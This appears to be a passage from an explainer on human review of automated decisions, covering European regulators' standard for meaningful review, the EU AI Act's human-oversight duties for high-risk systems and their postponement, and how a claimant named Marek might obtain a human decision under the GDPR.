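European data protection authorities have said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* isn't quite right when it says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. This standard should exclude an official who can only approve the program's decision. It doesn't require the reviewer to feel the seriousness of what she is doing, which would be hard for any court to check.

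The EU's AI Act adds duties for those who make or use high-risk systems, which include many that assess people for public benefits or credit, or help judges apply the law. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

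These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits, credit and justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Act's oversight duties would make the benefits program easier to control, but they don't entitle Marek to have a person decide his claim. If his office is in the EU, he has to rely on the GDPR for that. If a national law authorises the automated decision, his chance of a hearing depends on that law's safeguards.
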